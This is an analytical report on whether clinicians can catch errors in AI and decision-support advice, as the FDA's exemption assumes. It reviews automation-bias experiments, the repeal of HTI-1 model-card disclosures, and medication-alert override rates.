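In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomized experiment published in JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge the cause of patients' breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models, for example to overdiagnose pneumonia in old people. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when shown alone and by 9.1 points when shown with a heat map. The difference was not statistically significant, even though the heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the diagnosis.

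A heat map takes some skill to interpret, so a plain-language explanation might work better. Xu and colleagues compared the two with 153 primary care doctors, who each looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Each doctor saw its predictions in one of four forms: with only a confidence level, with a heat map, with similar images that had the same diagnosis, or with GPT-4V's written explanation.

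The doctors' first choice was correct in only 11.5% of cases without AI, and the AI raised that by about 21 points. They gained 25.8 points with the bare prediction and 17.7 with the written explanation, though the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.268). Wrong predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever form they saw. Zewe concluded in MIT's account of the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians caught the AI's errors.

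That conclusion is too strong. Only 11.5% of the doctors' unaided answers were right, so they had few right answers to lose. Each doctor saw two or three wrong predictions on average. If their unaided accuracy was the same on those cases, there was only about one right answer to lose for every three or four doctors. Accuracy would also stay the same if a doctor replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one. The experiment is good evidence that the AI helped, but it doesn't show how often the doctors caught its errors.

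The written explanations did make the doctors' confidence match their accuracy much better (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08 without AI), and the benefit remained when the AI was wrong. This matters for review because a doctor who knows she is unsure can order a test or call a dermatologist.

People with less training did worse. The same researchers asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles. With written explanations, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 when it was wrong. With the prediction alone, it rose by 8.6 and fell by 14.6. The researchers also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who relied more on the AI than the doctors did. Xu's explanation, in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, is that an expert compares the AI's reasons with what she already knows, while a less experienced user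 may treat them as evidence.

Relying on the exemption is worrying because some reviewers may not know enough to check the output. They include social workers and technologists as well as doctors, and even an excellent cardiologist may know little about rashes. The plain language the FDA asks for doesn't solve this, because an explanation can be easy to understand and still mislead a reader who lacks the knowledge to question it.

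The best result for explanations comes from a test of 76 dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). They were more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone (*p* = 0.013), and the gain did not depend on how experienced they were. It may have come from rejecting bad advice, accepting good advice more often, or both. An earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations also made dermatologists trust the system more, which helps only when the system is right.

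All of these experiments used images, and Criterion 1 excludes software that analyzes images from the exemption. Participants could compare the advice with the image, so the experiments probably make review look easier than it is for exempt software.

### Advice before or after the doctor's own judgment

Xu and colleagues also varied when the doctors saw the AI's prediction. Some doctors made their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The others saw the AI's prediction from the start and then reconsidered their answer with the prediction hidden. The two groups ended up about equally accurate.

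The researchers called a doctor deferential if her final answers were correct only when the AI's were. Showing the AI's advice first raised the share of deferential doctors most among those who got written explanations, by 19 percentage points. A likely reason is anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one sees first. A doctor who has already read a persuasive case for Lyme disease looks at the rash with that diagnosis in mind.

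The figure is less reliable than it seems. The researchers divided 153 doctors among eight combinations of order and explanation, about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 percentage points is three or four doctors. A doctor who ignored the AI completely could also count as deferential if she happened to be wrong on the two or three cases the AI got wrong.

Still, the researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, and the advice is sensible where a wrong answer would do serious harm. But the doctor must then do the whole job unaided each time, so the software saves her no time. The advice makes no sense for some tools, such as a reminder about a forgotten mammogram, which is useful because the doctor hadn't thought of it. The FDA's recommendations on Criterion 4 don't mention whether the doctor or the AI should give a diagnosis first, so a maker can show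 the AI's answer first and remain exempt.

### Time to check

In its examples of non-urgent software, the FDA repeats the assumption that the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the guidelines or studies behind a recommendation. It does not estimate how long this would take. An oncologist could easily spend an afternoon on the full study reports that the exempt cancer program supplies.

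Even short checks add up. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and her software makes two recommendations for each patient. Spending three minutes checking the basis of each recommendation would take her two hours a day. Few clinics could spare that much time, so she would have to choose which recommendations to check, and a wrong one may look no different from the rest.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affects experts. They asked 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this estimate because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumor cells, and the researchers used 25% as the threshold. The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate, an explanation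 of it, and markings on the cells the AI had detected. About half of the AI's results were highly accurate, and the rest had substantial errors. For half of the images in each round, a ten-second countdown ran on the screen.

Overall, the AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the participants did not choose well when to switch to the AI's side of the threshold. They switched in 67 of 560 estimates, correcting a mistake in 29 and replacing a correct answer with a wrong one in 38.

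The countdown didn't make such harmful switches more common, since there were 19 in 280 estimates with it and 19 in 280 without. It did make them worse. The average error in these cases was 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points otherwise. The researchers also measured how far each person moved toward the AI:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

Reliance was scored by how far participants moved from their first estimate toward the AI's, so someone who first said 20%, saw the AI's estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when participants faced a countdown (*p* = 0.017). More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident in their AI-assisted answers relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that she has checked the output.

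These results partly support the FDA's view that automation bias grows when a decision is urgent. They are too few to rule out a change in the number of harmful switches. Some switches might also have happened without any AI, because people often give different estimates of the same image two weeks apart. Earlier experiments outside medicine gave conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more. As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, a countdown differs from the pressure of a long list of cases.

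Counting tumor cells is routine work, and the patient is in no immediate danger while the pathologist does it. The FDA judges whether there is time to check by how long the patient can wait, which often differs from how long the doctor can spend. A doctor can check a drug allergy warning in seconds, even though it interrupts her in the middle of an order. A ranking of cancer drugs can wait a week, but she may not have a free hour in that week to read the studies.

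The FDA's examples also don't fit hospital routine well. One example is software that uses daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure readings to predict whether a heart failure patient will need to be hospitalized. It is not exempt because it gives a specific output and supports urgent decisions. The program that suggests intravenous fluids can be exempt, although a doctor might well choose the fluids in a few minutes at the bedside.

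In the agency's defense, a doctor can postpone a non-urgent decision until she has time to read. Urgency is therefore a workable test for excluding the worst cases, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has time to review the rest.

### What federal rules make vendors disclose

A separate federal rule, known as HTI-1, has required some of the information a reviewer needs. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health record software. Certified software supports care by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*. ONC wanted clinicians to have a consistent set of basic facts about the algorithms they use.

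Since January 2025, HTI-1 has required developers of certified software that supplies a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission score, to manage the tool's risks and let users see 31 "source attributes". These attributes, described in Nonalgorithmic's blog post about the rule's repeal, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performed in testing, and how the developer will maintain it. The attributes, which ONC calls an AI "model card", mostly describe how the developer built and tested the tool and don't explain its answer for an individual patient.

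ONC proposed dropping the model card in December 2025, as part of a rule called HTI-5. The proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven. The final rule removed only 14, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, described it as significantly scaled back. It still repealed the model card and the risk management duty. ONC published the final rule on October 28, 2026, and most of it takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress. Until then, developers have to provide the attributes.

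ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also said that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Most commenters on the model cards opposed removing them. Some replied that the main readers were the hospital committees that buy software and monitor its safety, not doctors treating patients, as Nonalgorithmic reported.

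The commenters have the stronger argument. A committee can spend a week on a validation study and decide for everyone in the hospital, while a doctor would have to repeat the work between patients. But ONC's observation about doctors weakens the case for the exemption, because Criterion 4 relies on makers giving clinicians much the same kind of information. If clinicians rarely open it, disclosure does little to help them catch errors. ONC also can't leave the safety of exempt tools to the FDA, because the FDA's device rules don't cover them.

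Criterion 4 remains in force, so makers that want the exemption will still have a reason to describe their data and testing. But a hospital that wants all 31 attributes will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the attributes into their purchase contracts and to require them again with every model update. A large hospital system may have the lawyers and bargaining power to insist on that, but a two-doctor practice probably doesn't, and it is also unlikely to have a committee to read the attributes.

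## How often clinicians accept wrong advice

A doctor who has the information and time to check a recommendation may still accept a wrong one. Automation bias can lead her to make errors of commission, such as prescribing an unsuitable antibiotic because a program ranked it first, and errors of omission, such as overlooking an allergy because the program gave no warning.

### How researchers measure it

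Hospital records seldom show which recommendations were wrong. Researchers therefore use cases with known answers, give clinicians wrong advice on some of them, and compare their decisions with those of clinicians who got correct advice or none. The measured effect of wrong advice depends heavily on which comparison they use. Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors are right in 70% of cases on their own, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. Wrong advice then lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with correct advice, but by only 10 compared with no advice. The 15-point difference is the improvement that correct advice would have brought.

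Some researchers count how often a clinician's answer matches the AI's mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which residents assessed breast images, measured automation bias this way. But a clinician whose answer matches might have made the same mistake without the AI, since symptoms that mislead the AI may also mislead the clinician.

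*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often doctors' diagnoses matched an AI assistant's wrong suggestions. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an assistant built on GPT-4o suggested diagnoses, which the doctors could see in only some of the consultations. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't, after statistical adjustment.

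So more than two-thirds of the apparent deference may have been shared error, and the remaining 17 points could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). The researchers had chosen difficult cases, which makes shared errors more common. Their listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

An experiment without an unaided group can measure how often doctors catch the software's errors, but it can't show how many of their mistakes the software caused, because some doctors might have made the same mistakes alone. Those cases still matter for the exemption, which relies on doctors to catch the software's errors.

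### Physicians trained to question the AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors working in Pakistan. The doctors should have been good at catching errors, because they had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, read diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

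Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Three doctors who didn't know which group a participant belonged to scored each answer's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps.

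Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the group with flawed recommendations.

These figures compare wrong advice with right advice. Everyone in the trial was offered ChatGPT's recommendations, so some of the 14-point difference may come from good advice that the second group didn't get, and the trial can't show whether that group would have done better without AI. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy below their unaided level, so wrong advice can do harm beyond the loss of good advice. How much of that harm occurred in Pakistan is unknown.

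In other respects, the 14-point difference probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation. The scores appear to average all six cases, and even the flawed group got sound advice on three of them. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the cases with flawed advice was about twice as large. Physicians who never opened ChatGPT's recommendations couldn't be misled by them, so the loss among those who did was probably larger still.

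Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the trial had no untrained group, so untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial therefore can't show that training doesn't work, but it does undermine the assumption that trained professionals will check the advice well enough because they are trained. These physicians had more preparation for the task than the exemption requires of anyone, and errors in the advice still lowered their scores.

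A later trial, led by Lahore University of Management Sciences, is testing a behavioral nudge, a small change in presentation that leaves the physician free to decide. According to its DecenTrialz registry entry, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians using ChatGPT-5.1 first get a baseline accuracy figure to anchor their expectations, then a color-coded confidence signal for each case. In March 2026 the entry listed the trial as recruiting, with 50 participants planned and no results.

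The colors can help clinicians catch more errors only if the model's confidence tends to be lower when its answer is wrong. Showing high confidence in a wrong diagnosis would probably make matters worse. A doctor who learns from the baseline figure that a model is right 90% of the time has good reason to trust it in general but still can't tell which answers to reject.

### Wrong answers with good-looking sources

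Qazi and colleagues wrote the errors themselves, and invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used the model's own mistakes in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and decided whether to keep or change their own.

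The published counts make it possible to work out how the physicians did when the system was right and when it was wrong:

| System's answer | Decisions | Physician correct before seeing it | Physician correct after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

The system helped overall because it was right seven times as often as it was wrong. But when it was wrong, the physicians ended with the correct answer only about a third of the time. The catch rate may have been somewhat higher, since a physician could reject the system's wrong answer and keep a different wrong answer of her own. When the system was right, the physicians still finished with a wrong answer in 67 of 644 decisions, a wrong-rejection rate of about 10%.

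Chanda and colleagues report a more favorable figure, with physicians resisting wrong advice 64.6% of the time, but it covers only the 48 decisions in which the physician had already found the correct answer. It is a fair measure of whether physicians keep a correct answer when given wrong advice. The exemption also requires them to catch errors when they don't know the answer beforehand, which is when they are most likely to want advice. In the 44 decisions where the physician and the system both started out wrong, the physician never reached the correct answer.

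In those 48 decisions, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited passages supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Physicians had trouble recognizing when a passage was about the right disease and the right drug but did not establish the answer.

This finding complicates the case for Criterion 4. The FDA exempts the cancer program largely because the program supplies its sources. The physicians in this experiment read the sources, and the errors they missed were mostly ones the sources seemed to support. But the sources also helped in the way the FDA would hope, because physicians almost always rejected a wrong answer when its sources looked irrelevant.

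The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good or bad citations at random. A physician who was already wavering may have been more inclined to see support in a passage, which would exaggerate the effect of the citations. The physicians may also have been more careful than they would be at work, since they had to rate every passage and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. But they couldn't look anything up elsewhere or see which guideline or textbook a passage came from, and doing either might have helped them catch an error.

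Whether doctors accept wrong advice depends partly on how easily they can check it, as well as on how convincing it looks. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more as an output becomes harder to verify independently. If so, doctors would catch fewer errors in a ranking of treatments than in a simple dose warning.

### Errors in finished drafts

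Reviewers can miss errors even when spotting them takes no special expertise. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), summarized in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit a draft or send it as it was.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last dismissed a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a diabetes complication that can kill within days.

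On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only five flagged the missed ketoacidosis. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

Reviewing a draft reply to a patient is similar to reviewing a treatment recommendation, although much software that drafts messages would not count as clinical decision support (CDS). A physician writing her own reply to a message that a child is vomiting and constantly thirsty must first decide what might be wrong. If she is given a draft, she can skip that step and check whether the reply reads well.

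The experiment had no group that wrote replies from scratch, so some of the errors might have occurred anyway. A physician who didn't know that the vaccine guidance had changed would have given the old advice herself. The physicians also knew that no real child was waiting for an answer, so they may have been less careful than usual and caught fewer errors.

Two of the four errors were omissions, in which the draft didn't mention an emergency. Better evidence on omissions comes from breast screening, where researchers compared the same readers with and without AI prompts. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviewed, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammography cases both ways. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The missing prompts evidently made readers less likely to find cancers they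 could find on their own.

The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set. Still, the fall is large, and disclosure can't easily prevent this kind of fall because a program that explains the spots it marks on an image gives no explanation for those it leaves unmarked.

### Experience

The idea that wrong prompts can impair good judgment is older than language models. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier work in which incorrect computer prompts made readers miss cancers they had identified correctly without them. The most detailed figures on the effect of experience come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks.

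The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had written the suggestions. They made the first ten correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

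Experience clearly helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of those images wrong. Like the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the study compared wrong advice with correct advice, so part of the fall in accuracy may reflect difficult images on which the radiologists got no help.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without an AI that wrongly marked some normal vessels. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. That last result is encouraging, but 30 readings per group are too few to be conclusive.

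Seniority may also make reviewers more skeptical without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images and then saw the AI's diagnosis. When the two disagreed, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis 65.8% of the time and senior residents 84.0%. When they rejected it, professors' final diagnoses were correct in 11 of 26 cases and senior residents' in 14 of 30. The AI in this study was usually right, so the professors' extra skepticism probably led to more wrong diagnoses.

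All three studies used images, which clinicians can inspect for themselves. Experience may protect specialists less against wrong advice when that advice is based on records they have never seen.

Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by humans and labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent under either label. Defenders of the exemption could cite this as evidence that doctors also follow bad advice from people. The result supports the claim that software is one adviser among many, but not the claim that doctors catch an adviser's mistakes. A mistaken colleague also misleads only the few doctors who ask him, while a faulty program can repeat its mistake in every hospital that uses it.

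### When patients' outcomes contradict the software

A doctor who can't spot an error in a single case might notice it over time from her patients' outcomes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. According to the instructions, an AI had classified the patients as having high or low sensitivity to the drug, but the classification was meaningless. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient had recovered.

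In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug worked equally well whatever the AI's label, with 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovering. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, so they withheld a useful drug from nearly half of the patients with the unfavorable label. Asked afterwards to rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, they gave it 69.5 on average for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct answer for both was 50.

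The physicians' treatment choices helped hide the mistake. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug. Anyone who looked only at recoveries would think the AI had been right. To find the error, a physician had to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label, but the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

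In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

The physicians knew nothing about the disease, so it made sense for them to rely on the label at first. They may also have assumed that somebody had validated the AI. In practice, doctors can check a classification against their training and the patient's history, so the experiments probably exaggerate how much they would defer to it. But the experiments also made learning easier than it is in a clinic. Each physician saw 60 comparable patients in one sitting and learned each result immediately, whereas a doctor in a clinic may wait months for an outcome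 or never hear of it.

The study had no group without labels and no group with labels from a human expert. The same researchers had found a similar pattern among internet users in earlier experiments that did not present the classification as AI-based, so the physicians may have been responding to labels in general. The physicians' attitudes toward AI made no measurable difference to whom they treated.

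These results matter most for errors that affect a whole group of patients, such as those over eighty. A doctor may not notice such an error even after sixty patients, and the exemption doesn't require anyone to tabulate outcomes by group.

### Rare errors and busy reviewers

People pay less attention to a system that is nearly always right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which reviews research on people who monitor automated systems, describes an experiment that varied the system's reliability. Participants detected more of its failures when it failed more often, but even then they detected fewer than people who did the task by hand.

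The experiments on doctors used far more errors than a useful product would make. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations were wrong in the group given flawed advice, as were 30% of the test suggestions in the mammography experiment and 22% of the drafted messages. In the dermatology experiment, where the errors arose naturally, the share was about 12%. These rates are unrealistic, as critics say, but they probably make the catch rate look too high, because a doctor who sees an error every few minutes has more reason to stay alert than one who sees an error once a month.

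The opposite effect is also possible, because someone who works with a program for a year may learn where it goes wrong, which a participant in a one-hour experiment can't do. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of health professionals who use generative AI for clinical documents, offers some support. Respondents who had encountered errors reported checking more thoroughly, while those who trusted the AI more reported checking less. On average, respondents said they verified about 70% of what the AI had drafted. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true figure may be lower. Some of the unchecked text may have been routine passages that experienced users could safely skim.

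Workload also affects how often people catch errors. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch them when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Most of the experiments gave participants one task and no interruptions, which again makes the catch rate look better than it would be on a ward.

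The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment outside medicine in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while annotating data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Medical software often has the same imbalance, since a doctor may be able to accept an order with one click but have to build an alternative from scratch. A maker could reduce the imbalance by making an order as quick to change as to sign, but the FDA's guidance on Criterion 4 doesn't ask for that.

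It is less clear which way the other limitations of these experiments skew the results. Samples of 20 or 44 doctors give imprecise results, which could be too high or too low, although journals may be more willing to publish a small study if its result is dramatic. Doctors working from written cases can't examine or question a patient and so miss clues that the advice is wrong, but they also avoid the distractions of a clinic. Participants probably catch wrong advice less often because they know their mistakes will hurt nobody, and more often because they know researchers are watching.

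The experiments used models that are now old: GPT-4o in the Pakistani trial and Llama-4 Scout in the dermatology experiment. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but doctors may not have become better at noticing the ones that remain. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested o3, a 2025 model that could use tools to check its work, and recorded 49 cases in which physicians placed their highest trust in a wrong output and 5 in which they distrusted a correct one.

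A more accurate program can make patients much safer even if doctors catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an older program is wrong in 10% of cases and doctors catch 40% of its errors. Six wrong recommendations per 100 cases get through. If a newer program is wrong in 1% of cases and doctors, trusting its record, catch only 20% of its errors, fewer than one per 100 gets through. But the doctors' review now stops one error in every 500 cases instead of one in every 25. The improvement comes from the software's accuracy, which the maker of an exempt program never has to demonstrate to the FDA.

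## How often clinicians override alerts, and what the rates show

The experiments suggest that clinicians accept too much wrong advice. But in practice they dismiss most of the medication warnings their software shows, which looks like the opposite of automation bias. Hospital systems log each warning and the response to it, so researchers can study hundreds of thousands of these decisions.

### From order to override

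When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software compares the order with the patient's record and a database of doses, allergies and drug interactions. If it finds a conflict, it shows a warning, often as the doctor signs the order. The doctor can then cancel or change the order, or override the warning by confirming the order anyway. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009) reports that some systems ask for a password or a reason first, while others let the doctor click the warning away. Van der Sijs led the project to introduce such a system at a Dutch university hospital, and began her research after doctors there complained about useless alerts and admitted that they often overrode them unread.

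Overriding an alert may be the right decision. The patient may have taken the two flagged drugs together for years, or the record may list an allergy she doesn't have. Following an alert can also be a mistake if the patient needed the drug.

Researchers define overrides differently. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* also counted an override when a doctor followed the alert at first but placed the same order again within 48 hours. Many doctors did this, and a simpler count would have recorded them as accepting the alert.

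Other override counts include responses that are hardly rejections. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%), but in 650 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Those are sensible next steps, but choosing one from a menu doesn't prove the clinician took it.

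No override rate includes the warnings that software should have given and didn't, since the count starts with the alerts that appeared.

### The main measurements

Most later work builds on van der Sijs and colleagues' 2006 review of 17 papers. In most of those studies, clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. The clearest exception was a teaching hospital where they overrode only 27% of the most serious overdose warnings.

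The range has barely changed since. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2% in 23 studies. Two later meta-analyses covered only drug-interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) found a pooled rate of 90% from 16 articles, and O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found 79.8% from a larger set. Individual studies in the second analysis ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so neither average is a good guide to any particular hospital.

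Single studies show some of this variety. Doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. On three cardiology wards in England, where researchers watched prescribers at work, the rate was 69% of 199 alerts, as Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) reported in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*. In primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had screened out many unimportant warnings, clinicians overrode about 60% of 24,849, according to *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*

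### Whether the overrides were right

Some researchers also ask pharmacists or doctors to read the charts and judge whether each override was appropriate. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) summarizes a 2018 study in which Nanji and colleagues did this for hospital inpatients. Over three years, clinicians at one institution overrode nearly 340,000 alerts. Nearly all the overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug warnings were appropriate, but most overrides of warnings about a patient's kidneys or age were not. The hospital used an older system it had built itself, so the results may not apply to the commercial systems most hospitals now have.

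Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of appropriate overrides ran from 29.4% to 100%. A few of their figures show how loosely it is connected to the override rate:

| Warning about | Setting | Override rate | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug allergy | Hospital inpatients | 81.9% | 96.5% |
| Two interacting drugs | Hospital inpatients | 68.2% | 62.0% |
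| Kidney function | Intensive care | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Kidney function | Outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% |
| A drug's risks in older patients | Intensive care | 2.3% | 14.3% |

The override rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians were right to dismiss alerts. It was highest for kidney warnings in intensive care, where clinicians dismissed nearly all of them and were usually right to do so. Outpatient prescribers dismissed a smaller share of their alerts, but most of those overrides were wrong. Intensive care staff rarely overrode warnings about older patients, and they were mostly mistaken when they did, though there were few such overrides to judge.

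Even among the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most at the Harvard-affiliated practices, 68.2% of the 496 sampled overrides were appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as a severe drop in blood pressure or serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction.

There is less evidence of actual injury. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected looked at clinical outcomes. In three early studies that van der Sijs reviewed, patients had an adverse event after 2.3% to 6% of overrides. Two of the three also assessed preventability, and heeding the alert could have prevented the injury in 0.8% of overrides in one study and in none in the other. But three later intensive care studies, which Poly and colleagues included, found more drug injuries after inappropriate overrides.

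### Two hospitals with the same rate

Suppose two hospitals each get 1,000 alerts from their software, of which 900 are false alarms and 100 warn of a real danger. Clinicians at the first hospital read the alerts and make some mistakes, while those at the second dismiss most of them by habit.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms overridden, of 900 | 880 | 810 |
| Valid warnings overridden, of 100 | 20 | 90 |
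| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Share of overrides that were appropriate | 98% | 90% |

The override rate is the same, but the second hospital has 90 potentially harmful overrides and the first has 20. A false alarm is a wrong output, so the catch rate *c* is the share of false alarms that clinicians override. The wrong-rejection rate *w* is the share of valid warnings they override. If *p* is the share of alerts that are valid, then

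override rate = (1 − *p*) × *c* + *p* × *w*

When *p* is small, as it is for most drug alerts, the override rate mainly reflects *c* and is a poor measure of *w*, the rate at which clinicians ignore real dangers.

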